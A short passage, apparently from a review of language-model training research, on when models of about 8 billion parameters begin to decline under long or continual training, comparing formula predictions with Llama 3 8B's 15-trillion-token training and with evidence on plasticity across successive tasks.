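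If the formula holds, a model with 8 billion parameters would begin to decline after about 10 trillion tokens, but Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion. Earlier research recommended 20 tokens per parameter as the most efficient use of computing power. For a model of this size, that is 160 billion tokens, so training would end long before the decline.

The evidence on sensitivity probably applies to practical models better than the results on dormant units do, because it comes from models closer to practical size, including Yano and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model. There is much less evidence on how large models respond to many successive changes of data. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite one earlier study of models with more than a billion parameters, which tested only eight tasks. Their own formula predicts that decline at that size starts after about 360 tasks of 5 billion tokens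 each.
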